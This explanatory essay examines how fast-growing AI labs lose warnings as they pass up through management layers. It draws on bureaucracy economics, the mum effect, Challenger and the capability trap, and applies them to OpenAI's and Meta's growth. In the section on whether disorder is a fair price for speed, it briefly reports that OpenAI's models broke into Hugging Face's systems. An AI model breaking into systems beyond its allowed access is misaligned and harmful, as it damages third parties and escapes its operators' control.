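# How fast-growing AI labs become inefficient, and how their leaders learn of problems staff can see

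## How problems get lost on the way from staff to leaders

Frontier labs are companies, or divisions of companies, that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the AI division of Meta. These labs have grown from hundreds of people to thousands in a few years. The chief executive of a fifty-person lab can hear about a faulty safety test over lunch, but in a lab of several thousand, the engineer who finds the fault may sit four or five managers below anyone who can stop a release or fund a repair. Passing a problem to someone with that authority is called escalation, and it fails often enough that researchers have studied these failures.

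Most research on how problems get lost between staff and leaders is older than the AI labs. Economists in the 1960s wrote about government departments, psychologists ran experiments on students, and sociologists later analyzed industrial disasters. But their explanations rest on rank, deadlines and embarrassment, which are also common at AI companies.

### Four failures that look alike

Suppose a lab releases a model based on results from a broken test, and its leaders learn of the fault only afterwards. This could have happened in several quite different ways that look the same from outside the lab.

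The engineer who found the fault may have told nobody. Researchers use the term organisational silence for a shared habit among staff of not raising problems because speaking up seems dangerous or useless. Or the engineer may have told a manager, who told a director that the test was "a bit noisy", and the director then told a vice president that testing was on track. This is information filtering, in which a message is lost or softened as each level of management decides what to pass up. Or perhaps nobody softened the message, but the knowledge was split between teams. One team knew that the test was unreliable, another knew that the release depended on it, and nobody was in a position to see both facts. Finally, it may have been a disregarded warning, which reached someone able to act, clearly and in time, but led to no action.

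The diagnosis matters because different causes need different remedies. An anonymous reporting line helps when staff keep quiet, but not when the chief executive has read a memo and set it aside. Removing a layer of managers reduces filtering, but it can scatter knowledge further if those managers were the ones combining it. Leaders and staff also have reasons to prefer one diagnosis over another. Leaders look better if nobody told them than if they heard and went ahead, and staff who kept quiet would rather believe that nobody would have listened. A message in an executive's inbox can settle some of these disputes, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence, since people raise many concerns aloud.

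### The arithmetic of hierarchy

Gordon Tullock, an economist who had spent nine years in the US Foreign Service, likened a large organisation to the party game in which players whisper a sentence from one to the next. In 1965 he wrote that he expected error to grow exponentially with the number of people in the chain, as quoted in Stefanie Haeffele and Anne Hobson's Econlib essay on his work. *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1964) suggests that officials at the top of a tall hierarchy may get a picture that is too cheerful and too close to what they already believed. The paper is a short summary of a much longer book, and it gives this as one hypothesis in a list, without evidence.

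Oliver Williamson, later a Nobel laureate in economics, expressed the idea as a formula in 1967. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) recounts that he started from experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which each person reproduced the previous person's copy of a text or drawing. After eighteen redrawings, an owl had become a recognisable cat. People who passed on texts could be quite satisfied that they had left out nothing essential. Williamson concluded that a hierarchy loses information even when everyone in it wants the same thing, and loses more when they do not.

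His variable *a*, a number between 0 and 1, stood for the share of a superior's intentions that a subordinate fulfils. The same reasoning works for news travelling upward. If each level passes on a fraction *a* of what matters, and nobody higher up restores what a lower level dropped, then *n* levels pass on *a*ⁿ. (Williamson's own exponent is *n* − 1, because he counted the bottom rank as a level.)

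If every manager in a lab has eight direct reports, two levels of management can cover 8² = 64 people, and four levels can cover 8⁴ = 4,096. If *a* is 0.8, a respectable figure for any single conversation, the share of problems that reaches the top is 0.8² = 64% with two levels and 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% with four. The two extra handovers account for the whole drop, since each person is still as good at passing problems on.

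If the large lab adds a second, independent route to the top, and a warning has a 41% chance of arriving by each, it fails on both with a probability of 0.59 × 0.59 ≈ 0.35, and so has about a 65% chance of arriving. To achieve as much with one route, every manager in the chain would have to pass on 90% of warnings instead of 80%. Downs had already reached the same conclusion, that leaders need duplicate channels and ways to skip intermediate levels, even though these look wasteful, to check how far the official channel distorts what they hear. The calculation assumes that the routes are independent. Two routes that end at the same chief of staff, or that run through people who all think the problem minor, are little better than one.

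A lab can also cut levels by giving each manager more people. With sixteen reports per manager, three levels cover the same 4,096 staff, and 51% gets through. But a manager with sixteen reports has less time for each, and if that lowers *a* below about 0.74, the gain disappears. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn describe this as the central trade-off, and the net effect can be positive or negative.

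Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz argued in 1978 that loss of control need not limit a firm's size if employees cannot tell when their superiors are checking their work. The 2015 paper dismisses this result because it depends on brave assumptions. Their argument still has some merit when applied to news travelling upward, and Tullock himself favoured unannounced reviews of subordinates' work. An executive who occasionally reads the raw test results sees information that no manager has summarised.

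The formula leaves out many factors, some of which make the problem worse than *a*ⁿ suggests and some less severe. Deliberate distortion makes it worse because it is selective. Suppose managers at each level pass on 95% of good news and 80% of bad. If staff at the bottom see equal amounts of both, then after four levels two-thirds of the news that reaches leaders is good. Leaders see no gap in their information that would make them suspicious, and the company looks healthier to them than it is.

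News of an emergency reaches leaders quickly, while a vague worry is held up at each layer of management. But a rush to ship leaves managers less time to listen, and it can set off a capability trap, a loop in which pressure for output cuts the time people spend fixing the causes of problems.

Summarising often helps leaders. A manager who drops nine trivial complaints and passes on the tenth may have lost nothing important. According to another Econlib essay, on experts inside bureaucracies, a large organisation relays each piece of information less reliably than a small one but gathers more of it, so its leaders may still know more in total. The 0.8 figure is only an illustration, but the compounding does occur in real companies.

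### Why people keep quiet

Bad news can also stop with the first person who hears it. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser published an experiment on what they named the mum effect, people's tendency to delay, soften or withhold bad news from those it concerns. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes the set-up. While a volunteer worked at a dummy task, an experimenter came in to say that another participant should phone home, for good news in some sessions and bad in others. After the experimenters left, the other participant, who was really an accomplice, walked in. Of 36 volunteers, 35 mentioned that there was a message. When the news was good, 82% also said so, but when it was bad only 26% did, even after the accomplice asked whether they knew anything else about the call.

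So recipients learned that there was a message, but mostly not what it said. A 1972 follow-up showed that people were reluctant to give bad news to the person it concerned. Volunteers told that person all of the good news but only half of the bad, while 85% passed the news on, good or bad, to a bystander it did not affect. The person most affected by a failing project is usually the one who runs it, and that person may be the last to get an honest account.

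Kindness seems to partly explain why people withhold bad news. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked students to imagine that they had glimpsed a friend's exam result. On a seven-point scale, reluctance to share it averaged 5.4 for a failing score and 2.3 for a pass, and fear of distressing the friend predicted it far better than fear of blame. Whether the friend asked in person, by text or by email made no difference. The study involved friends rather than bosses, and an imagined exam puts nobody's career at risk. People can be reluctant even when they don't know the recipient. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers left postcards on public transport in five European cities as if they had been lost. In four of the cities, finders returned more of the postcards with favourable messages, but only when the message was important.

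Head and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 35 students played middle managers, with explicit instructions to relay budget decisions to the supervisors below them. The students relayed the refusals, and did so face to face more often than by memo or telephone, the opposite of what the experimenters had predicted. A clear duty to pass on bad news may remove much of the reluctance to do so, but these students were passing it down, not up. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reviews several studies in which subordinates trimmed the negative part of what they told superiors. Ambitious people who distrusted their supervisor appeared to trim the most, although the findings are inconsistent.

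*Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) introduced the term for widespread withholding of information about potential problems within an organisation. *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter account by the same researchers, traces it to managers who fear criticism from below and assume that employees are self-interested and that management knows best. These managers ask for little feedback and react with irritation to what they get. Staff conclude that speaking up is pointless and withdraw, which makes them look as uncommitted as the managers had assumed. Senior managers then take the silence for agreement.

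Two of Morrison and Milliken's predictions have opposite implications for a fast-growing lab. Tall hierarchies should increase silence among staff, because leaders rarely meet, and so rarely trust, the people at the bottom. But a shared belief that speaking up is dangerous forms more readily where membership is stable, so it should form less readily in a lab that doubles its staff in a year. Newcomers might speak more freely for a while, until they pick up this belief from colleagues.

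Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 full-time employees in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Of these, 34 (85%) had at some point felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with a superior. The most common subject was the competence or performance of a colleague or boss (37.5%), followed by problems with how the organisation ran (35%). Asked for reasons, 30% mentioned fear of a label such as "troublemaker", 27.5% damage to relationships, 25% futility and 22.5% retaliation. People therefore worried more that colleagues would no longer want to work with them than that they would lose a job or promotion. In a job that depends on favours and informal information, losing colleagues' goodwill can also end a career.

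Of the 34 who had held back, 26 said that co-workers also knew of the problem and were uncomfortable raising it. Several had learned to keep quiet by watching what happened to others. The reasons people gave for keeping quiet are more useful than the 85% figure, which can't be generalized to all workers because the sample was part-time business students who volunteered for a study about speaking to superiors.

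In a 2011 paper based on interviews and surveys, James Detert and Amy Edmondson described five unspoken rules about speaking up at work. People believe that suggesting a change will sound like an attack on whoever designed the current arrangement, and that speaking up will hurt their careers. They also believe that they need solid data or a ready solution before speaking, that they shouldn't go over the boss's head, and that they shouldn't embarrass the boss in public. People apply these rules without checking whether they fit their own boss, so even a receptive manager can hear nothing. The perceived need for solid data discourages safety concerns the most, because they usually begin as a hunch about an odd result.

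*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) defines psychological safety as a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk-taking. In practice, this means members can admit errors and raise concerns without punishment. Edmondson distinguished it from cohesion, which can suppress disagreement, and from permissiveness. In 51 work teams at one manufacturing company, teams with more psychological safety showed more learning behaviour, which accounted for the link between safety and team performance. A team's confidence in its own ability was not associated with learning behaviour once Edmondson controlled for psychological safety. These are associations within a single firm, and good performance may itself make a team feel safe. The findings are also limited to teams, whose members can be frank with one another even when their manager leaves their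 concerns out of the report to the next level.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its seven crew members died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings had stiffened in the cold. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, had found damaged seals after earlier flights. In a conference call with NASA the evening before the launch, they argued against flying at such a low temperature. After NASA managers challenged the recommendation, Thiokol's managers left the call to confer among themselves, then returned and withdrew it.

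Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, spent years in the archives and proposed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the decision came from the normalisation of deviance, in which repeated departures from a standard come to seem acceptable because nothing bad has yet followed. She rejected the more obvious explanation that managers gambled with lives to keep a schedule. The first eroded seal was a departure from the design. Engineers analysed it and decided there was enough margin, and the next shuttle returned safely. After that, people expected some erosion and compared each slightly worse case with the last one instead of the original design. Each step went through the proper reviews. By January 1986 the organisation had signed off on damaged seals many times, and the engineers who wanted a halt had to prove that cold made the damage worse.

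That launch shows three of the four failures, while the fourth, silence, hardly applies. Thiokol's initial objection stopped partway up, and the presidential commission that investigated found that the senior officials who gave final approval had never heard of it. The evidence about temperature was fragmented, because the engineers had concentrated on flights with damaged seals. The link between cold and damage was clear once investigators added the flights without damage. The NASA managers on the call heard a direct warning and went ahead.

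That last evening is also the weakest part of Vaughan's account. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies the study of disasters to AI, accepts Vaughan's idea of the normalisation of deviance but also draws on a book co-written by Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who opposed the launch. According to the paper, a few engineers warned repeatedly, but pressures at both Thiokol and NASA kept those warnings from controlling the decision. Charles Perrow, a sociologist of accidents, had objected more bluntly that managers overruled engineers because they had the power to, and that Vaughan was wrong to explain this by culture.

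These readings call for different remedies. If the people on the call sincerely no longer saw the danger, reviewers new to the problem and better charts might have saved the crew. If some of them did see it but lacked the standing to stop the launch, better charts would not have been enough. Vaughan explains well how NASA lived with eroding seals for years, but Perrow's reading seems to fit better with the reversal of a recommendation within a single evening.

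### The same ideas applied to AI developers

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, written at the organisation SaferAI, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) warn that staff at each level of management in an AI company have reasons to perform well and report good news, so senior managers may receive only a small fraction of the information relevant to risk. Downs proposed the same hypothesis about sixty years earlier, and they support it with argument rather than data from any lab. They recommend that a named senior manager own each risk, that a chief risk officer challenge those managers without owning any risk, and that internal auditors report to a committee of the board. The last of these is a bypass channel, a route that does not pass through the managers of whoever raises the concern, and it provides the second route in the worked example.

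Kroll and colleagues doubt that a company can assemble safety from such parts. They list familiar hazards in technology firms, including constant rush and a "no bad news" culture, which they illustrate with Silicon Valley Bank. The bank's risk staff found in an internal test that rising interest rates would hurt its bonds. They responded by changing the assumptions in the bank's model. About two and a half years later, the bank collapsed after selling bonds at a loss. Borrowing a comparison from the sociologist Susan Silbey, Kroll and colleagues argue that engineers tend to respond to such stories by treating culture like an operating system that someone can install. But culture grows out of a company's history, incentives and distribution of power, and these determine whether a safety practice works once it is in place.

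Many firms assign someone to argue the other side, but in experiments on team dynamics this has limited effect when the dissent is not sincere or colleagues see it as a formality. A critic who lacks independence, information, protection or influence creates the appearance of scrutiny but changes little. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge, however, that some kinds of team training help people speak up across ranks. Their evidence comes largely from aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight, so it is unclear how strongly it applies to a software company that can withdraw a faulty model within hours.

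The two papers come close to agreeing that an organisation should decide in advance which concerns will be decisive. Kroll and colleagues say that permission to raise a concern achieves little if the organisation debates the matter afresh each time. Campos and colleagues ask developers to fix beforehand which safeguards a given level of capability requires, and to halt development if they cannot provide them. Such a rule covers only the dangers that someone thought to measure, so an engineer who is uneasy about something else still has to persuade a manager.

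## OpenAI's growth, and how inefficiency feeds on itself

An engineer who sees a problem needs a manager who knows the systems and has time to listen, and rapid growth makes such managers scarce. Calvin French-Owen, a co-founder of the software company Segment, described OpenAI's growth in the essay *Reflections on OpenAI*, three weeks after leaving OpenAI (French-Owen, 2025). The company had a little over 1,000 employees when he joined in May 2024. A year later it had more than 3,000, and he was in the top 30% by tenure.

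He wrote that growth at that pace breaks everything from reporting lines to hiring. Nearly every leader had a drastically different job from the one they had two or three years before, and he thought this alone explained about 70% of leadership departures. OpenAI had mostly promoted people for having good ideas and carrying them out, but noticing that two departments are building the same thing takes a different skill.

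Staff did almost everything on Slack, a workplace chat service, and French-Owen received only about ten emails while he was there. He found Slack workable for people who pruned their channels and notifications, and very distracting for anyone less organised. But people who prune their channels see less of what other teams are doing. OpenAI also had several Slack workspaces with different permissions.

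Teams often duplicated one another's work. OpenAI had three or four prototypes of Codex, its coding agent, before it pushed for a launch. French-Owen saw about half a dozen libraries, or packages of reusable code, for routine jobs such as managing queues of tasks. No central committee planned the code, so whichever team did the work usually decided how to do it. The main back-end program became "a bit of a dumping ground", and he said the automated checks on the shared code broke more often than people would expect. He added that internal teams were working hard to improve this.

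He also admired much about the company. Senior executives regularly joined in on Slack, and good ideas could come from anyone. When the Codex team asked for experienced ChatGPT engineers to help it meet its launch date, two arrived the next day. A team of about 17 built the product in seven weeks. Executives who read the same channels as engineers can learn of problems without waiting for managers to report them. But nobody can follow the messages of 3,000 people, and French-Owen worked on a successful product team, whose messages executives had good reason to read.

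### Headcount and structure up to late 2026

By March 2026 OpenAI had 4,500 employees and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees*. The figures came from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not immediately verify them, according to Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026* (2026). OpenAI's actual headcount may have fallen short of the 8,000 target.

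Employees told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had lost much of its focus in 2025 and that its structure had become a mess, according to Futurism's *Code Crimson*. In March 2026 Fidji Simo, then second to the chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company would stick to its core business and not be "distracted by side quests", according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). To focus on that business, OpenAI had been moving people and computing power from experimental research projects to ChatGPT, according to a Financial Times report summarised by American Bazaar. Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research, left in January after the company repeatedly turned down his requests for more resources.

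More than a dozen executives, including Simo, had left OpenAI between the start of the year and late August, according to 24matins' *OpenAI secoué par une vague de départs au sommet* (2026). One source in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) called the departures an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders, a harsher explanation than French-Owen had given for the earlier ones.

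OpenAI's head of safety was also reportedly leaving in July, and a single executive would take charge of both research and safety (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, but OpenAI said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). When an executive leaves, employees who had raised a concern with that person have to find out who is now responsible for it, and may have to start again.

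Staff could still change their leaders' minds. In October, *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) used internal Slack messages to describe a dispute that employees won against Greg Brockman, the company's president. But leaders can easily miss one engineer's message about an unreliable test, which is much harder to notice than a dispute that many employees join.

### Pairs, newcomers and duplicate work

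A group of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, since each person can pair with *n* − 1 others and dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice. When a company triples in size, the number of pairs rises about ninefold.

| Date | Employees | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 1,000 | 0.5 million |
| Mid-2025 | 3,000 | 4.5 million |
| March 2026 | 4,500 | 10.1 million |
| End of 2026 (planned) | 8,000 | 32.0 million |

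In real organisations, only a tiny share of these pairs talk to each other. A strict hierarchy of 3,000 people needs just 2,999 reporting lines, and teams, managers and written documents make most other conversations unnecessary. The formula therefore overstates how much time people spend talking, but it is a better guide to how many pairs could be duplicating work without knowing it.

When an engineer at a small company needs a queue library, a colleague will probably know whether one exists. At a company where most people arrived within the past year, asking around may take longer than writing a new one. If six engineers reasonably write their own, a bug common to all six libraries has to be fixed six times. The next newcomer has to compare all six, and may decide to write another instead.

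Newcomers also take up the time of the people who know the systems. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to stop work to teach the new ones, and a larger group has more to coordinate. Brooks called this an outrageous oversimplification, but a company that triples in a year then has two newcomers for every veteran. If the veterans fall behind on their own work, their managers ask for more staff, who also need teaching. The loop weakens once hiring slows, because newcomers learn the systems and can teach others.

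The Codex team took on two more engineers shortly before its launch deadline and still met it. They were experienced ChatGPT engineers, so they needed much less teaching than new hires would have, but the ChatGPT team lost their help.

### The capability trap

Duplicate libraries and broken tests would matter less if someone regularly cleaned them up. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) explains why this work tends to stop, drawing on more than a dozen case studies of companies in industries from semiconductors to oil.

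In their model, output depends on the hours people work and on capability, meaning how much each hour produces. Capability grows slowly when people fix the causes of problems and declines when they don't. A manager who is short of output can ask for longer hours, which raises output at once but only while the overtime lasts. The manager can instead have staff fix the causes of problems, which makes later hours more productive, but only after a delay. The delay can be a few months for machines in a workshop and several years for a complex process such as product development.

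Most managers facing a deadline ask staff to work more hours. Once staff have no more hours to give, they find time by skipping maintenance, training and documentation. Output rises at first because capability takes time to fall. When capability does fall, output falls short again, so managers apply more pressure and staff take more shortcuts. The loop can also help a company, since fewer breakdowns leave more time to prevent the next ones, but in most of the organisations studied it made things worse.

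Managers caught in the trap tend to overestimate how much their staff were slacking. Suppose they need six more productive hours per person each week and put pressure on staff, who find two by cutting breaks and four by cutting training and repairs. The managers see output rise by six hours' worth and conclude that staff had been slacking, though only a third of the gain came from extra effort. The damage from the skipped training and repairs appears months later, and managers mistake it for more slacking.

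Staff add to the confusion by hiding the shortcuts. Engineers at one firm called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club", because everyone overstated their progress and hoped that someone else's defects would be discovered first. Firms also promote the people who rescue late projects, so more and more of their senior managers succeeded by working that way.

One of the cases closely resembles OpenAI's duplicate libraries. A company wanted to build a collection of designs and software for its engineers to reuse. Each engineer could finish a project sooner by not documenting work for the collection, and this kept the company from reusing much. Reuse faced another obstacle at OpenAI, where French-Owen found that researchers were unlikely to work on anything they considered boring or already solved.

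### A worked illustration

In this example with invented numbers, a team has 100 working hours a week. It loses 20 to rework (redoing things that went wrong) and uses 10 to fix the causes, which leaves 70 for new output. Each month, growth adds 3 hours to weekly rework, and each weekly hour of fixing causes removes 0.3 hours, so the 10 hours of fixing exactly offset the growth. If the team stops fixing causes, it gains 10 hours a week at once, but weekly rework then rises by 3 hours every month.

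| Month | Weekly output with fixing | Weekly output without | Running total of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 80 | +10 |
| 2 | 70 | 77 | +17 |
| 3 | 70 | 74 | +21 |
| 4 | 70 | 71 | +22 |
| 5 | 70 | 68 | +20 |
| 6 | 70 | 65 | +15 |
| 7 | 70 | 62 | +7 |
| 8 | 70 | 59 | −4 |

Leaders who watch output see it jump 14% in the first month, and it doesn't fall below the old level until the fifth. By then, the manager who stopped the fixing may have been promoted. Total output stays ahead for seven months, so a manager judged only on six months of results would do better to stop.

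Recovering loses more output than the team gained by stopping the fixes. If the team starts fixing causes again in the sixth month, it faces 35 hours of rework. If it spends 20 hours a week on causes, rework falls by 3 hours a month, and output is 45, 48, 51, 54 and 57 before returning to 70. On the scale of the last column, the team gained 20 by stopping and loses 95 by recovering. Leaders would see output fall from 68 to 45 in the month the team resumed fixing causes, and many would call the effort a failure even though it was sensible.

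OpenAI's latest targets make this choice more tempting. In early December 2026, Brockman told staff in a memo that the company's main measure would be "time-discounted revenue" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*). This measure gives revenue less weight the later it arrives. He also wrote that most projects should aim at shorter horizons, such as six months, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. At the end of November, annualised revenue was about 20% below the company's internal target.

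Six months falls just short of the break-even point in the table by coincidence, but any discount on later revenue, or any shorter horizon, makes repairs look less worthwhile. Brockman still kept some long-term investments, such as drug development, and asked for more efficient use of computing power, which he tied directly to revenue. Repairs whose benefits are harder to measure are less protected.

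### Evidence that companies can escape

In 1991, the chemicals company Du Pont found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, yet its equipment ran 10–15% less of the time. A team there built a game in which staff ran a simulated plant and saw the delayed effects of skipping maintenance. At plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, direct maintenance costs fell an average of 20%, while at 23 comparable plants they rose 7%.

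BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, used the same game. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but pumps eventually went 58 months between failures instead of 12. One team there stopped the refinery from burning off butane gas, which took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year. Its members had known about the problem and how to solve it for eight years. Repenning and Sterman blame the delay on a shared belief that there was no time for such work and that it would make no difference.

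These comparisons are encouraging but not conclusive. The plants that adopted the programme may have had better managers to begin with, and BP had announced plans to close the Lima refinery, which gave the remaining staff a strong reason to improve it. *The Capability Trap* (2017) extends the theory to a bridge collapse in Minneapolis and the US health care system. A theory that fits so many failures is easy to apply after the fact, so controlled comparisons like Du Pont's are better evidence than further examples.

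### Problems that staff solve and never report

Leaders could escape the trap sooner if they knew how much time staff were losing. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) shows why they often don't know. The researchers spent 239 hours watching 26 nurses at nine hospitals, most of them chosen for their reputation for excellent nursing. They recorded 194 failures, of which 28 were errors and 166 were obstacles such as missing medicines or broken equipment.

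Nurses worked around 93% of the obstacles and did nothing more about them. The other 7% included every case in which a nurse even drew attention to the problem. One nurse who ran out of clean linen took some from another unit, along with several extra sets for her colleagues. This solved her problem but risked leaving the other unit short. Coping with such failures took an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift.

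The nurses were conscientious. Nine of the ten whom the researchers watched for a full shift stayed afterwards, unpaid, for an average of 45 minutes. Most of those asked said they found it gratifying to get round an obstacle. Of twelve nurses interviewed, 70% thought their manager expected them to cope alone. The hospitals had also given nurses more independence, which left fewer managers nearby with the authority to fix problems between departments.

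People keep quiet in this way with little fear, though fear was behind much of the silence that Milliken and colleagues found in their interviews. Capable people hide problems simply by solving them, so a company that hires them and leaves them alone should expect many problems to stay hidden. The night before the Codex launch, five people stayed up until four in the morning to deploy OpenAI's main program, which took hours. An executive watching the launch the next day would have seen that it succeeded, but not that the deployment process needed repair.

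Workarounds are easier to detect in a software company than in a hospital. A nurse who borrows linen may leave no record, but computers log failed tests, repeated runs and slow deployments, so a lab can count many of its workarounds without waiting for anyone to complain.

### Whether disorder is a fair price for speed

French-Owen's essay can also be used to defend disorder. Nobody could know in advance which design for a coding agent would work, so it was sensible to build several prototypes. He valued OpenAI's willingness to change direction quickly. He also described almost every other cost as a rounding error compared with the cost of its computer chips, and on that scale the money wasted on half a dozen queue libraries is trivial.

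The worked illustration partly supports this view. If a company will discard a program within seven months, the team that never fixes it does better. Repenning and Sterman themselves note that improvements don't last as long where products and people change quickly. An AI lab can therefore reasonably spend less on repairs than an oil refinery.

But the defence works better for prototypes than for the systems they are built on. A prototype's faults stop mattering once it is rejected, while a program that every product depends on may last for years, and each new product makes it harder to replace. The disorder that comes with speed can also harm people who never agreed to it, as when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

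OpenAI has fallen behind Anthropic in revenue, but it is unclear whether poor organisation is the cause. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026), citing TIME figures, reports that by August 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, against about $40 billion for OpenAI, and that Anthropic's Claude Code had become a leading tool for developers. Launching Codex in seven weeks had not secured OpenAI's lead. Altman admitted "missteps" in product direction and in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. But a well-organised company can also choose the wrong products, and Altman's admission does not show whether poor organisation contributed. OpenAI responded by winding down side projects, including its video app Sora, which should at least leave fewer teams to coordinate.

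### Whether AI-written code helps

Coding agents could weaken several of these loops. French-Owen found Codex very good at navigating a large codebase. Such an agent could point an engineer to an existing queue library, merge six libraries into one, or write the documentation that people skip. Newcomers could ask it questions instead of interrupting a veteran. In the worked illustration, suppose agents double the rework that each hour of fixing removes, from 0.3 to 0.6. The team then needs only 5 hours of fixing to hold rework steady, and its output rises from 70 to 75.

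But agents also produce more code that can go wrong. If they double the monthly growth in rework as well, from 3 hours to 6, the team again needs 10 hours of fixing and loses the gain. The net effect depends on whether a lab uses its agents mainly to add features or also to clean up existing code, and a team under pressure for revenue will be tempted to add features.

Human review of code can become the bottleneck. According to public figures that French-Owen cited, Codex generated 630,000 pull requests, or proposed code changes, in the 53 days after its launch. That is almost 12,000 a day, and careful teams have someone read each change before accepting it. French-Owen thought Codex's biggest advantage over its rivals was letting users start several tasks at once and compare the results, which also gives them more to read.

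Suppose a team writes 50 changes a week and its reviewers can properly check 60. If agents raise the number of changes to 100, the queue grows by 40 every week. Reviewers can let it grow, which wastes much of the speed the agents provided, or they can approve changes they have barely read. Such approvals are the kind of shortcut that leads into the capability trap, because releases speed up at once and the faults appear later. A second AI model can do some of the checking, but it may miss the same faults as the first and may not detect that another team has already built the feature.

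Reviewing code is also one way engineers learn how their systems work and what other teams are doing. If they stop reading code closely, fewer of them will notice odd results that should be treated as warnings.

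## Meta and Google DeepMind, two labs inside large companies

Meta and Google earn most of their money from advertising. OpenAI's leaders run little besides an AI company, but the executives who set priorities for AI researchers at Meta and Google also have social networks or a search engine to protect. A warning from those researchers can fail for the reasons already described, or because acting on it would conflict with the needs of another business.

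### Blankevoort's essay

In July 2025 Tijmen Blankevoort, a research scientist who worked on Meta's Llama models and had resigned, posted a 2,000-word essay on the company's internal bulletin board. The technology news site The Information obtained it. According to *Meta researcher criticizes company's AI culture in scathing essay* (2025), he wrote that he had yet to meet anyone in the generative AI division who truly enjoyed being there, and that "to most, it's not even clear what our mission is". The division had nearly 2,000 people. NDTV's *Metastatic Cancer* (2025) quotes him as describing "a culture of fear". He blamed constant performance reviews and repeated layoffs for draining motivation and creativity, and he thought the trouble had spread throughout the company.

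The press accounts include no reply from Meta to the essay. *Meta AI Division Faces Internal Crisis Amid Culture of Fear* (Sharma, 2025) reports that Meta insisted it had chosen people for the layoffs based on their performance, while many of those affected said they had consistently met expectations. Both could be right, because a manager who has to name someone will pick the person ranked last even when the whole team is doing well. Fortune (2025) quotes an anonymous post alleging that this happened at Meta, but the person who wrote it worked at Microsoft and was repeating a friend's story.

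Blankevoort's essay is good evidence of what he saw. Leaving had removed his main reason to keep quiet, and he posted under his own name, where colleagues could contradict him. Others in the division had complained of infighting, burnout and lack of focus in the months before. But people who resign tend to be unhappier than people who stay, and he could have known only a fraction of his 2,000 colleagues. He had even less basis for diagnosing all of Meta. The essay also cannot show that fear made the models worse, because Llama 4 had disappointed that April and that could just as easily have demoralised the team.

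Another former employee remembered Meta more fondly. In *What it was like working on LLMs and security at Meta (2022-2026)*, Saxe (2026) called its engineering culture the most exciting he had ever been part of, but added that at its worst it could feel like "a perverse psychology experiment".

### What ranking does to the cost of a warning

In June 2026, Gergely Orosz, who writes the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, described Meta's review system after talking with engineers there. Managers receive a quota for each performance band, and they argue down the ratings of other managers' staff so that their own staff will rank higher. Engineers learn to keep every number that might come up, from business impact to code committed, above their peers'.

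Suppose an engineer spends two weeks of a six-month review period, about 8% of it, tracing a fault in another team's system, and has no work of their own to show for that time. This would hardly matter if the engineer were judged against a fixed standard, but in a ranking against colleagues of similar ability, the engineer could drop several places, below people who ignored the fault. If the fault is in the engineer's own work, rival managers can also cite an honest report of it against the engineer. Such rules make psychological safety hard to maintain, because even a sympathetic manager cannot control how the other managers use the information.

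This argument rests on incentives, and Orosz gives no example of Meta ranking someone lower for raising a warning. But a low rank matters more when layoffs are coming, and in April 2026 Meta's staff learned that 10% of them would lose their jobs on 20 May. For a month, everyone had a reason to look productive and avoid trouble.

### From four overhauls to fifty reports per manager

Meta had meanwhile been rearranging its AI staff. In June 2025 it bought 49% of Scale AI, best known for labelling training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its AI strategy. By August it was planning its fourth AI overhaul in six months, according to Reuters' *Meta plans fourth AI restructuring in six months, report says* (2025). The plan divided the new Superintelligence Labs into four groups, for large models, products, infrastructure and long-term research. Meta offered some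 recruits up to $300 million over four years, according to The Decoder, but a few left for OpenAI within weeks.

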